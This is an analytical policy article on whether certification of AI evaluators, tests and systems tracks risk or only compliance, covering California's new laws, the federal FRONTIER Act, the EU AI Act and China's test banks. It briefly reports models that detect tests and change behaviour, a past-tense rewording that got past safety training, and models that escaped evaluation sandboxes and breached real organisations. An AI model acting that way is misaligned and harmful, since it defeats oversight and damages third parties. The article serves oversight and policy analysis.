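# Approved-list certification of AI safety evaluations: does it track risk or only compliance?

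## What is an approved list, and when does a certificate tell you about risk?

In AI safety, an approved list is a published or official set of evaluators, tests or AI systems that a public or private body has accepted against stated criteria. Few of the people who buy, use or regulate an AI system can examine it themselves, so they rely on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a system can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. An evaluator is an organisation that carries out evaluations or audits. With a list, outsiders know in advance which evaluators, tests or systems the body will accept.

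Governments and companies took up the idea quickly in 2026. In September, California created a registry of AI evaluators and set standards for "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Recent US laws and bills use that name for outside evaluators that a government designates or licenses. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported that executives of six technology companies signed a White House document the same month that includes a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". These measures are too new for anyone to have counted the harms they prevent, but we can already work out what a listing or certificate could show. That depends on exactly what the keeper of the list vouches for.

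### Evaluators, tests and certified systems

The keeper of a list of evaluators vouches for organisations. The formal term is accreditation, which means recognising that an evaluator or certifier is competent to do a defined kind of work. Keepers may also set conditions on independence. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, asks in its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) that no frontier AI company (a developer of the most capable models) own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on its findings. Whether developers should choose and pay their evaluators at all is a separate dispute. An evaluator's place on the list is not evidence about any particular AI system.

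The keeper of a list of tests approves each test as an acceptable way to check some stated property. The approval does not cover whoever runs the test or the systems that pass it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a measurement instrument that is valid in one context may not be valid in another, so users have to re-examine its validity for each new use. A listed test stays approved even when its use changes, so somebody has to keep checking whether a test that worked for last year's chatbots still works for this year's autonomous agents.

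A certificate is a statement by an authorised body that a system, process or organisation met stated criteria at a stated time. The first thing to check is which of these it covers. A list of certified systems comes closest to what a buyer wants, but ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, also allows the object to be a process, design, claim, person or whole organisation, among others. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) noted that people most often associate certification with standards for quality and environmental management, which cover how an organisation runs itself. The AI counterpart is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company could satisfy all of it and still sell a product that does nobody any measurable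 good.

An audit checks a developer's controls, documents and conduct against stated criteria, with or without testing the model. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year for an audit "of compliance with the requirements of this Section" (quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). One of those requirements is to publish a framework describing how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. An auditor who finds everything in order has confirmed that the developer complied with the statute, but the risk could still be high.

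### Compliance, risk reduction and validity

Compliance means meeting the written requirements, whether or not this makes harm less likely or less severe. Risk reduction means that harm becomes less likely or less severe than it would have been without certification. A developer can file every document the law demands while its model keeps a dangerous flaw. Fixing that flaw would lower the risk even if the developer never applied for a certificate.

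The formal definitions used in certification concern compliance. ISO/IEC defines conformity assessment as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", and a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated". Whether certification tracks risk therefore depends on whether the stated requirements are the right ones. ISO/IEC also separates verification, which can confirm claims about results already obtained, from validation, which can confirm that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. A claim that a model refused 98% of the test prompts in March needs verification, while a claim that the model is safe for teenagers to use needs validation, which is much harder.

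Construct validity is how far a test measures the property it is said to measure. A test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests has low construct validity if the model merely reacts to alarming keywords. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) for language models and found that 53.4% of the articles presented evidence of construct validity. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These figures are a loose guide to the tests a regulator might approve, because the benchmarks were academic and just 8.1% of them concerned alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as people intend. But the review also found that alignment benchmarks often target properties with contested definitions, such as "harmlessness", and a regulator would face the same difficulty.

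Predictive validity is how well a test result forecasts a later outcome, measured separately. For the refusal test, this means whether models with better scores go on to have fewer incidents of misuse. Buyers of certified systems care about this property most, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. A test could in principle forecast incidents well while measuring something other than what it is labelled as measuring, and buyers would have little reason to mind, at least until developers began training their models to pass it.

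### Four conditions for a lower risk

A certificate lowers risk only if the evaluator is competent and honest, the test measures the hazard, the deployed system matches the tested one, and the developer acts on failures.

Competence is of limited use without time and access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get little time, access or information. According to NPR, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its public release but got four. The voluntary standard under which SecureBio disclosed this puts the time that an independent evaluation often needs at 20 business days or more. Even if an accreditor had inspected SecureBio and found it excellent, it would still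 have had four days. Access may be improving. OpenAI has since agreed to give four evaluators model checkpoints, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Honesty needs a different remedy, the back-check, in which a second party repeats part of an evaluation to detect error or dishonest reporting.

Even well-qualified evaluators can fail to agree if nobody has clearly defined what they are judging. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a study in which three certified psychiatrists rated the safety of language models in mental health conversations. Their agreement was between 0.087 and 0.295, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The paper attributes this to the property being too loosely specified to measure reliably. That seems right, and choosing the psychiatrists from an approved list would not have helped.

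So the test has to measure the hazard. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), on tests in which people attack a system to find its failures, sets three requirements for inferring safety in use from a test result:

1. The sample must be large enough to separate a real difference from noise. Zero failures in 100 independent trials is still compatible with a failure rate of about 3%, which over a million uses would be 30,000 failures.
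2. The test inputs must resemble what the system will meet in deployment.
3. Good performance must extend beyond the particular prompts in the test, so that a pass is evidence of a safety property "rather than of having learned to pass".

Models do fall short on the last of these. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions research in which rewording a harmful request in the past tense got around a model's safety training.

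How much a certificate tells you about risk also depends on whether the tested system matches the one in use. Companies frequently update their systems without giving third parties access for a new assessment, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), so a product may change within a week of being certified. The two can also differ from the start, because evaluators often test a model by itself, while the public uses a product with its own instructions, tools, access rules and filters.

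The last condition is about what the developer does with a bad result. NPR describes the intended cycle as testing, then fixes, then more testing before a decision on release. Outsiders can see little of this. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026 and written by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, reviewed 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and identified 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these, or 86%, it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. Some companies surely fix things without announcing it, so 86% is an upper limit on inaction, and the true rate may be well below it. Even so, the result gives little reason to assume that failures lead to repairs. Most developers in that period also had no certificate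 to lose, which advocates of certification want to change.

### A hundred systems

Suppose 100 AI systems come up for certification and 20 of them have a serious flaw. Every system that passes a test gets a certificate. Test A fails 60% of the flawed systems and 10% of the sound ones. Test B fails 10% of each group.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed systems: fail / pass | 12 / 8 | 2 / 18 |
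| Sound systems: fail / pass | 8 / 72 | 8 / 72 |
| Certified systems | 80 | 90 |
| Flawed share of certified systems | 8 of 80 (10%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |

With no test, a buyer who picks a system at random has a 20% chance of getting one with a serious flaw. The chance falls to 10% if the buyer picks from systems certified under Test A, but stays at 20% under Test B.

The arithmetic is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in odds. Before the test the odds of a flaw are 20 to 80. To get the odds after a pass, multiply by the share of flawed systems that pass and divide by the share of sound systems that pass:

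$$\frac{20}{80} \times \frac{0.4}{0.9} = \frac{1}{9}$$

One flawed system for every nine sound ones is a flaw rate of 10%. When flawed and sound systems pass at the same rate, the multiplier is 1 and a pass carries no information, however strict the test is. A version of Test B that failed half of the flawed systems and half of the sound ones would look demanding but leave the flaw rate at 20%. Determining whether a certificate means anything therefore requires separate evidence of which systems were flawed, in addition to published pass rates.

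So far nothing has happened to any of the systems. There were 20 flawed ones before Test A and there are 20 after it. If all 100 go into use and people use them as before, harm stays where it was, however good the test. Test A has produced information, and an effect on harm depends on what people do next:

- If developers or regulators withhold the 20 systems that failed, 8 flawed systems remain in use. The price is 8 sound systems that nobody gets to use.
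- If developers repair the 12 flawed systems that failed, all 100 can go into use with 8 flawed ones among them.
- If developers repair nothing and just retake the test, and chance alone decides the new result at the same rates, about 13 of 92 certified systems are flawed after one retake (14%). Further retakes push the figure back towards 20%.
- If later updates introduce a serious flaw into one in nine of the 72 sound certified systems, then 16 of the 80 are flawed. That is 20% again, and every certificate is still on the wall.

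Keeping the systems that fail Test B off the market would also reduce the number of flawed systems in use, from 20 to 18, but withholding ten systems chosen at random would work just as well.

Comparing these certified and uncertified systems could mislead anyone who later tries to measure whether certification worked. Under Test A, 10% of certified systems have the flaw, compared with 60% (12 of 20) of uncertified ones. A researcher might therefore find six times the incident rate among uncertified systems, even if certification had changed none of them. A similar gap can appear without a working test if careful developers are the ones who apply. This is called a selection effect, because the difference arises from safer organisations seeking certification rather than from certification making them safer.

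The example also counts flawed systems rather than the harm they cause. If the 8 flawed systems that slip through have most of the users, the real gain is much smaller than it appears from comparing 10% with 20%. Those 8 may well also be the most capable systems. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that advanced models increasingly detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, so evaluations may underestimate risk in the systems that most deserve scrutiny.

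Information can be worth paying for all the same, because it supports decisions. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, put this formally. An organisation should take a decision $D$ on evidence $E$ only when its confidence that the decision is warranted exceeds a threshold that rises with the stakes:

$$\operatorname{Conf}(D \mid E) > \tau(D)$$

The confidence is a property of the evidence, not of the system. In their illustration, two hospitals use the same diagnostic model with the same 94% accuracy. One introduced it through a randomised rollout, logs every case in which a clinician overrides it, and monitors for drift. The other has only the accuracy figure. The first hospital can defend its decision to use the model and the second cannot. But nothing in the example makes the first hospital's patients safer at the time of the comparison. They become safer when the monitoring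 finds a problem and staff act on it.

### The case for certification

Supporters of certification have a market-based answer to the problem of failing systems that stay in use. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou and colleagues, Digital Trust Council, July 2026) starts from the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". When buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones with the same marketing, they discount every seller's claims equally. A developer that pays for safety teams and outside testing then cannot charge more for the result, so it has little commercial reason to keep paying for them. In a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners cited in the paper, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

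Voluntary disclosure does not solve this, in their view. A developer that documents its system's weaknesses reveals them to regulators, plaintiffs and competitors, while a rival that keeps quiet avoids that exposure. The disclosures are also unverified. An independent certificate would let buyers, investors and insurers favour the better systems. In the example of the hundred systems, customers leaving the 20 that failed would have the same effect as withholding them.

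The paper acknowledges that most existing schemes could not support this. It compares ten instruments, from the EU AI Act to corporate toolkits, and finds them strong on internal process, but none required evidence that an AI system benefits the people it serves. It therefore proposes basing certification on outcomes, with five requirements: comparable results, evaluation of deployed systems and not just models, measures of benefit as well as risk, independent governance, and a signal the market can interpret. Law would set minimum requirements, standards would specify them in technical detail, and certifiers would check against the standards. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) takes a similar view of certification, arguing that it turns written frameworks into "verified practice". Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, also favour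 independent verification of safety claims, but pair it with a system for reporting harms after release because, they argue, even perfectly designed policies will not prevent all of them.

The lemons argument explains why an informative certificate could change what developers do, through the fourth condition, without any regulator ordering a repair. But it only works if the certificate is informative, and the paper's own description of current evaluations casts doubt on that. In response to the objection that certification is not yet feasible, the paper argues that developers already produce plenty of evidence, such as pre-release evaluations and red-team results, and that the lowest tier of certificate could rely on it. Yet it earlier describes current evaluations as aimed at the wrong unit, open to gaming by the most capable systems, and confined to a single moment. Independent checking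 would make the reported results more trustworthy, but the tests would still measure the same things. A lowest-tier certificate might therefore be closer to Test B than to Test A.

The examples from other industries leave a similar gap. The authors describe how SOC 2, an auditing standard for data security, became nearly compulsory once corporate buyers insisted on it, and how LEED certification made the environmental performance of buildings understandable to non-experts. Both cases show that buyers can come to want a certificate, but the paper gives no figures for breaches avoided or energy saved. The authors also concede that certification may change little if buyers keep choosing by price, speed and brand, so they want certification written into procurement rules, insurance pricing and regulation.

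Sceptics reply that evaluations are too limited to rely on this heavily. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* quotes the UK government's AI testing institute as saying that its evaluations are "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety". On this view, such regimes reverse the burden of proof, because developers may carry on until someone else shows that a particular system is dangerous.

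## How does an evaluator get onto an official list, and what gets it removed?

In 2026 California became the first US state to regulate who may conduct AI audits, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a law-firm summary. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September. AB 1405 sets up a registry that auditors must join if they want to check compliance with state law. SB 813 lets the state designate some auditors as IVOs, a voluntary status. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would go further and license evaluators only if their methods are good enough.

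### Joining California's registry

AB 1405 applies to "covered AI audits", which are audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. An organisation may therefore not need to register if it only measures whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon and doesn't check controls against a Californian statute.

The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires an auditor to give the state's Government Operations Agency:

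- its business name and contact details
- a list of the California laws or regulations under which it conducts audits
- any relevant certifications or accreditations it holds
- a description of itself and its services, in no more than 500 words
- a standard operating procedure, which names the standards it applies and gives the basis for any claims it makes about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its methods.

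Only the operating procedure bears much on audit quality. An auditor that makes no claims about validity has nothing to substantiate, and it may also redact trade secrets. The law requires no exam or minimum experience for registration. The agency must post a notice that registration is not a recommendation or endorsement by the state, which seems fair, since the agency checks very little when it registers an auditor.

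Auditors already on the registry face stricter rules. An auditor must turn down work if a financial, business, employment or other tie would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, although reasonable pay for the audit does not count as one. It may not review a system that it designed or operated for the client, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. The team must collectively have the skills for the job.

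People working on an audit also may not look for or accept a job with the developer while the audit is under way. An earlier version of the bill barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the enacted wording apparently allows them to start within days of signing the report.

At the end of the audit, the auditor gives the client a report with the scope, the results, the supporting evidence and, where appropriate, measures to fix each deficiency. The report must also describe the audit's limits, including material gaps in access. If a developer cut the auditor's time short, as OpenAI did with SecureBio, a reader would expect to find that in the report. AB 1405 requires the auditor to keep the report for ten years, but it does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the agency.

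Enforcement, including removal from the registry, starts with complaints. Any member of the public can report misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency may then investigate. Outsiders will usually not have seen the audit, so the useful complaints will probably come from insiders. The law forbids auditors to retaliate against employees who report them. Any violation is a ground for removal and for referral to the Attorney General. Before removing an auditor, the agency must give it written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the removal.

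Licensed accountants and accounting firms can meet the independence and reporting rules by following their profession's own standards. If the agency finds a violation, the California Board of Accountancy investigates.

An auditor could therefore stay on the registry even if ten systems it approved went on to cause serious harm, as long as it followed the rules each time.

### Becoming an IVO

SB 813 defines an IVO as an auditor with demonstrated expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an applicant for designation must submit its qualifications, the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, information that addresses the agency's designation criteria, and any documents the agency needs to verify the application.

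The agency has not yet written those criteria. It must at least consider whether the applicant can assess risk, has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest, and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge market rates, but it may not accept payment that depends on its findings or have any "operational or management dependence" on a company it assesses.

Operational dependence could be difficult to judge. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR, a nonprofit evaluator, investigated. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the investigation used about $400,000 of OpenAI model credits, which OpenAI supplied free, and that the model METR worked with came from the same family as one in the attack. Free credits do not break a rule against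 pay that depends on results, but the agency will have to decide whether an evaluator is operationally dependent on a company when it needs $400,000 worth of that company's product to investigate it.

SB 813 also tells the agency to write procedures for suspending or terminating a designation. These have to take account of:

- failures to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in the application, audit reports or required disclosures
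- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate documentation
- conduct that reasonably calls the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence into question
- lapses in cybersecurity.

The law's wording on competence is broad enough to cover an IVO that keeps missing serious hazards, but the law doesn't require the agency to check for this.

The annual report will not help much either. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a summary of its standards and methods, any changes in governance or funding that affect its independence, and any changes to its application. It does not have to report how many systems it assessed, how many problems it found, or how many of the systems it approved later had serious incidents. An IVO would already have the first two figures, so requiring them would have added very little work.

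According to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 813 would have created a commission to publish minimum standards for compliance with California law and advanced standards for systems that substantially exceed it. IVOs would have been "effectively super-auditors" able to judge whether a system went beyond compliance. The enacted law has neither the commission nor the advanced standards. Instead, the agency will draw on existing standards and consult working groups, whose members must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An IVO may still know more about risk than an ordinary registered auditor, but the law does not give it a higher standard to apply.

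### What a developer gets from an audit

Neither California law requires a developer to hire an auditor, but SB 813 offers an incentive to do so. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, and advises developers to decide deliberately whether to get one and to document the decision.

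The wording doesn't favour the defendant, though, so a plaintiff could presumably use the same audit to show that the developer knew about a flaw and didn't fix it. Developers might respond by fixing what auditors find, as legislators would want, but they might also look for auditors who write less down.

### When the rules start

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought their deadlines forward. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) sets deadlines of 1 May 2027 for the IVO rules and 1 December 2027 for the registry. Mondaq gives both dates for the registry, but only the December date is correct.

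| | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Agency publishes IVO application rules and criteria | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Agency opens the auditor registry | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban on unregistered auditing begins | 1 January 2029 | No change |

The ban is in a separate section of AB 1405 that the order does not affect, so joining the registry is optional for about 13 months, and the auditors with the most to hide can stay off it. The order also sets no date for designating the first IVO.

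### What California's November report would add

The same order called for recommendations on tougher rules by 16 November. Its ideas included verifying developers' safety frameworks against standards "determined to be adequate by an independent verification organization", which would have let evaluators judge the adequacy of the standards they applied.

The Government Operations Agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, rejects that arrangement. According to the summary in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, which would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment.

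Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) says the report recommends licensing IVOs and revoking the licences of those that fail to maintain enough independence or technical expertise. It also raises the possibility of state officials assigning the evaluators. A licence would be worth far more than today's designation, because developers would have to buy the service. Yet an IVO could keep its independence and expertise and still approve dangerous models year after year, and it's not obvious that either ground for revocation would apply.

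Another of the report's recommendations might let officials compare what IVOs had approved with what later went wrong. It would expand the reporting of safety incidents to government and cut the deadline for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The report deals only with catastrophic risk, so it would not directly help people who evaluate hiring software for discrimination, although its co-authors argue that a system of credentialed auditors would make other harms easier to evaluate too. Legislators cannot introduce bills to enact the recommendations until they return on 7 December.

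### The federal FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would create a national licence for IVOs. The bill dates from July 2026 and is not law. Jefferson Public Radio reported that in November Newsom was still citing the lack of federal AI rules as a reason for California to act.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires every "very large frontier developer" to retain a licensed IVO. Such a developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. To get a licence, an applicant submits a plan that sets out its methods and how it will keep them up to date, how it will prescribe corrective action and check that the developer takes it, and who will do the work, including subcontractors.

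A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must then make two findings before granting the licence. The first is that the applicant has demonstrated independence from the AI industry, not just from one client. The second is that every element of its plan is "adequate to ensure" that the models it assesses achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation. California's SB 813 has no equivalent to the second finding. It requires an applicant to describe its methods but does not expressly require the agency to find that they work.

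The meaning of "acceptable" is therefore important. The bill defines it as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. On the simplest reading, that is a comparison of expected values:

$$\text{expected benefit} > p \times L$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a catastrophe and $L$ is the loss if it happens. A model with $100 billion of expected benefits could pass despite a 5% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, which is an expected loss of $50 billion. Regulations might require more, but the definition doesn't limit the risk from a sufficiently useful model. It also doesn't distinguish between the people who get the benefits and the people who bear the risk.

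An official who took the word "ensure" literally might license nobody, because the evidence that current tests measure what they are supposed to is so weak. The duty to retain an IVO begins only after the Under Secretary has licensed one with capacity to take on the work, so the strictest reading would lead to no assessments. I expect officials to settle for methods that look reasonable by current standards, which makes the finding closer to California's approach than it first appears.

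#### What a licensed IVO would do

Section 5 of the bill gives an IVO much better access than most evaluators have had. The developer has to provide unredacted materials, records, staff and systems on request, as far as the assessment reasonably requires them, and the IVO has to describe any material limits in its report. The work also covers models that a company uses internally and has not released. It runs in a cycle:

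1. At least every six months, the IVO sends an assessment report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or will do about the recommended corrections.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends that opinion and a summary of the findings to the Under Secretary, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

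The Belfer Center review looked for documented responses to evaluators' findings and found few. Under this procedure, a developer would have to respond in writing, and a qualified person would have to comment on the response.

The bill also covers models that change after an assessment. If an IVO concludes that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must report this within seven days. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate findings. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use.

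#### How an IVO would lose its licence

The bill would require its regulations to list findings that oblige the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence. Most concern the IVO's own conduct and circumstances. An IVO would lose its licence if its plan is materially misleading, if it departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, if it is no longer independent of the industry, if technology makes its methods obsolete, or if it neglects its duties under section 5.

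The remaining ground for losing a licence is that models verified by the IVO "fail to achieve or have failed to achieve" acceptable levels of risk mitigation. The IVO can keep its licence if it shows that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections, and that the failure happened because the developer didn't make them. This exception seems sensible, because without it an honest evaluator could lose its business when a client ignored its advice. It might also encourage IVOs to pad every report with possible deficiencies to protect themselves, but a long list of vague warnings should not be enough, since the corrections they recommend have to be adequate.

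The Under Secretary would find it hard to apply this ground by waiting for disasters. Suppose a careless IVO works with five developers, each of which has a 1% chance of a catastrophe every year. The chance that none of them has one in five years is $0.99^{25}$, or about 78%. If a careful IVO had cut each developer's yearly risk to 0.1%, the chance would be about 98%. The Under Secretary could therefore learn very little from five years without a catastrophe about whether an IVO was careful.

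Under the bill, inadequate mitigation is enough for removal, even without a catastrophe. Officials could infer it from an extra assessment or from incidents such as a loss of control or the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Developers would have to report such incidents within 72 hours.

Revocation would also be the main penalty a careless IVO faced. Section 5's fines of up to $1 million per violation per day apply to developers. Licensed IVOs would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. There is a decent argument for some immunity, since few nonprofits could insure themselves against a billion-dollar disaster. But it also means that little else will keep standards up if the Under Secretary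 is reluctant to revoke licences, perhaps because there are only three IVOs and developers need them. The bill does at least require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, to report every year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs.

### Illinois, Connecticut, Europe and the UK

Illinois's SB 315 regulates developers through a yearly compliance audit. The FRONTIER Act contains a similar audit for a larger group of developers, separate from the work of IVOs. The Act's auditors would not need a federal licence, but they would need demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other. The developer would first decide whether a candidate qualified.

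Connecticut has opted for an IVO pilot. A pilot would be a good place to test outcome measures, because officials could closely track what happens to a handful of verified systems.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 already sets out how certifiers are listed and delisted. National authorities designate "notified bodies" to assess certain high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. A notified body must be independent of the developer and the developer's competitors, employ competent staff, carry liability insurance and keep information confidential. It may not sell consulting services that would compromise its independence. If it stops meeting the requirements or fails in its duties, the authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation.

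When a body's status changes, the Act also requires the authority to assess how the change affects the certificates the body has already issued, and to make it suspend or withdraw any it should not have issued. Neither Californian law has a rule like this, so an auditor's clients could presumably keep showing its reports to customers after its removal.

Notified bodies have a limited role, however. Developers assess their own systems in most of the high-risk categories listed in the Act itself, and no notified body certifies general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT. The European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate these models. The Next Web reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June.

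The UK government has been more cautious. Its 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance starts with a voluntary code of ethics for practitioners and a skills framework that could later support professional certification. This is slow, but it avoids officially approving methods that nobody has validated. Miles Brundage and colleagues have proposed an accreditation programme for the auditors of frontier AI companies. Whoever ran it would have to decide, as governments do, what to accredit the auditors for.

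### Inputs, processes and outcomes

These requirements fall into three groups. Input criteria cover what an evaluator has or is, such as its staff and financial ties. Process criteria cover how it works, including its methods, records and conduct. Outcome criteria cover what happened to the models it verified. A dash in the table means the scheme has no criterion of that kind.

| List | Step | Input | Process | Outcome |
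|---|---|---|---|---|
| California registry (AB 1405) | Entry | Business details; laws audited under; certifications held; description of services | Operating procedure; basis for any validity claims | – |
| | Removal | Conflicts of interest; recent employees of the client on the team; unskilled team | Ignoring available standards; auditing own work; job-seeking during the audit; defective reports, records or updates; retaliation against staff | – |
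| California IVO (SB 813) | Entry | Qualifications; expert staff; independence; no pay tied to results | Methods and metrics; approach to assessing risk; handling of conflicts | – |
| | Suspension or termination | Conflicts that impair independence | Departure from standards; misrepresentation; poor records; doubtful conduct; cybersecurity lapses | – |
| California's November 2026 proposal | Revocation | Too little independence or expertise | – | – |
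| FRONTIER Act licence | Entry | Independence from the industry; qualified staff and subcontractors | Adequate methods, corrective-action procedure and plan for updating methods | – |
| | Revocation | Lost independence | Misleading plan; departure from plan; obsolete methods; neglect of duties | Verified models fail to reach acceptable risk mitigation |
| EU notified body | Designation and withdrawal | Legal status; independence; staff; insurance | Quality management; confidentiality; assessment procedures | – |

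The outcome column has only one entry, from a bill that Congress has not passed. A lack of outcome criteria is hard to avoid at the entry stage, because a new evaluator has not yet verified any models it could be judged by. The FRONTIER Act's requirement of adequate methods is a forecast rather than an outcome criterion, because officials have to assess the methods before the IVO has done any licensed work.

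Removal decisions, unlike admission decisions, can draw on an evaluator's record, though officials might hesitate to use it. An evaluator that takes on the riskiest developers will see more failures than one that sticks to safe clients, even if it does better work. Judging evaluators by a simple count of incidents would therefore drive good ones away from the systems that most need them. The FRONTIER Act's exception for IVOs that gave adequate warnings removes part of this problem.

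A regulator could also check evaluators' performance without waiting for real failures, by planting known flaws in a model and seeing which applicants find them without being told what they are. Laboratories in other fields take comparable tests on samples whose contents only the examiner knows. None of the schemes in the table expressly requires such a test, although the agencies could presumably add one when they write their detailed rules. The test would cover only the kinds of flaw the regulator thought to plant, but it would provide much more evidence of an evaluator's ability than a 500-word description of services.

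### Competence has to include containment

An evaluator can be independent and very good at finding dangerous capabilities, and still cause harm during a test. To find out whether a model can break into computer systems, evaluators give it tools and a target and let it try. In 2026, models in tests run with Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI systems, reached real companies. In July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, and that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

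Developers make these mistakes too, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. The Governor of California refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. The problem is common enough for the keeper of a list to ask evaluators whether they can cut the model off from the open internet or limit it to named addresses, whether anyone has confirmed that the pretend targets do not share an address with a real business, and whether someone watches the test as it runs and can stop it. When a developer and an outside evaluator run a test together, they also need to agree on who checks the configuration, because each could easily assume the other has done it.

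SB 813 comes closest to covering containment because it lists cybersecurity lapses among the grounds for suspension. Its minimum criteria for designation mention technical expertise but not containment. The FRONTIER Act would let officials examine containment as part of an applicant's methods, but does not name it, and the security protocols in section 5 are meant to protect developers' trade secrets and confidential information. California could still add a containment requirement to the criteria due in May 2027. Officials should check containment before an evaluator receives a model, because suspending the evaluator after the model escapes does not help a company it has broken into.

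## How are safety tests and standards approved and validated?

An evaluator on an official list still needs a test to run or a standard to audit against. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* points to a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects. China, the international standards bodies, the EU and a private American company each have their own way of deciding which tests and standards to approve. In all four cases, a committee, an agency or the scheme's owner decides, and no one first has to show that passing is associated with less harm.

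### China's question banks

China has gone furthest in writing down pass marks. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services, mainly those that can shape public opinion, and supports their official registration. About 40 organisations drafted it, including universities, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and companies that would have to meet it, such as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. Two government agencies then issued it, and it took effect on 1 November 2025.

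The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", which range from inciting subversion to spreading obscenity or false information, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations, such as leaking trade secrets, harm to other people's rights, and wrong or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information. To test a service, an assessor draws random samples from three banks of questions:

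| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of every risk |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

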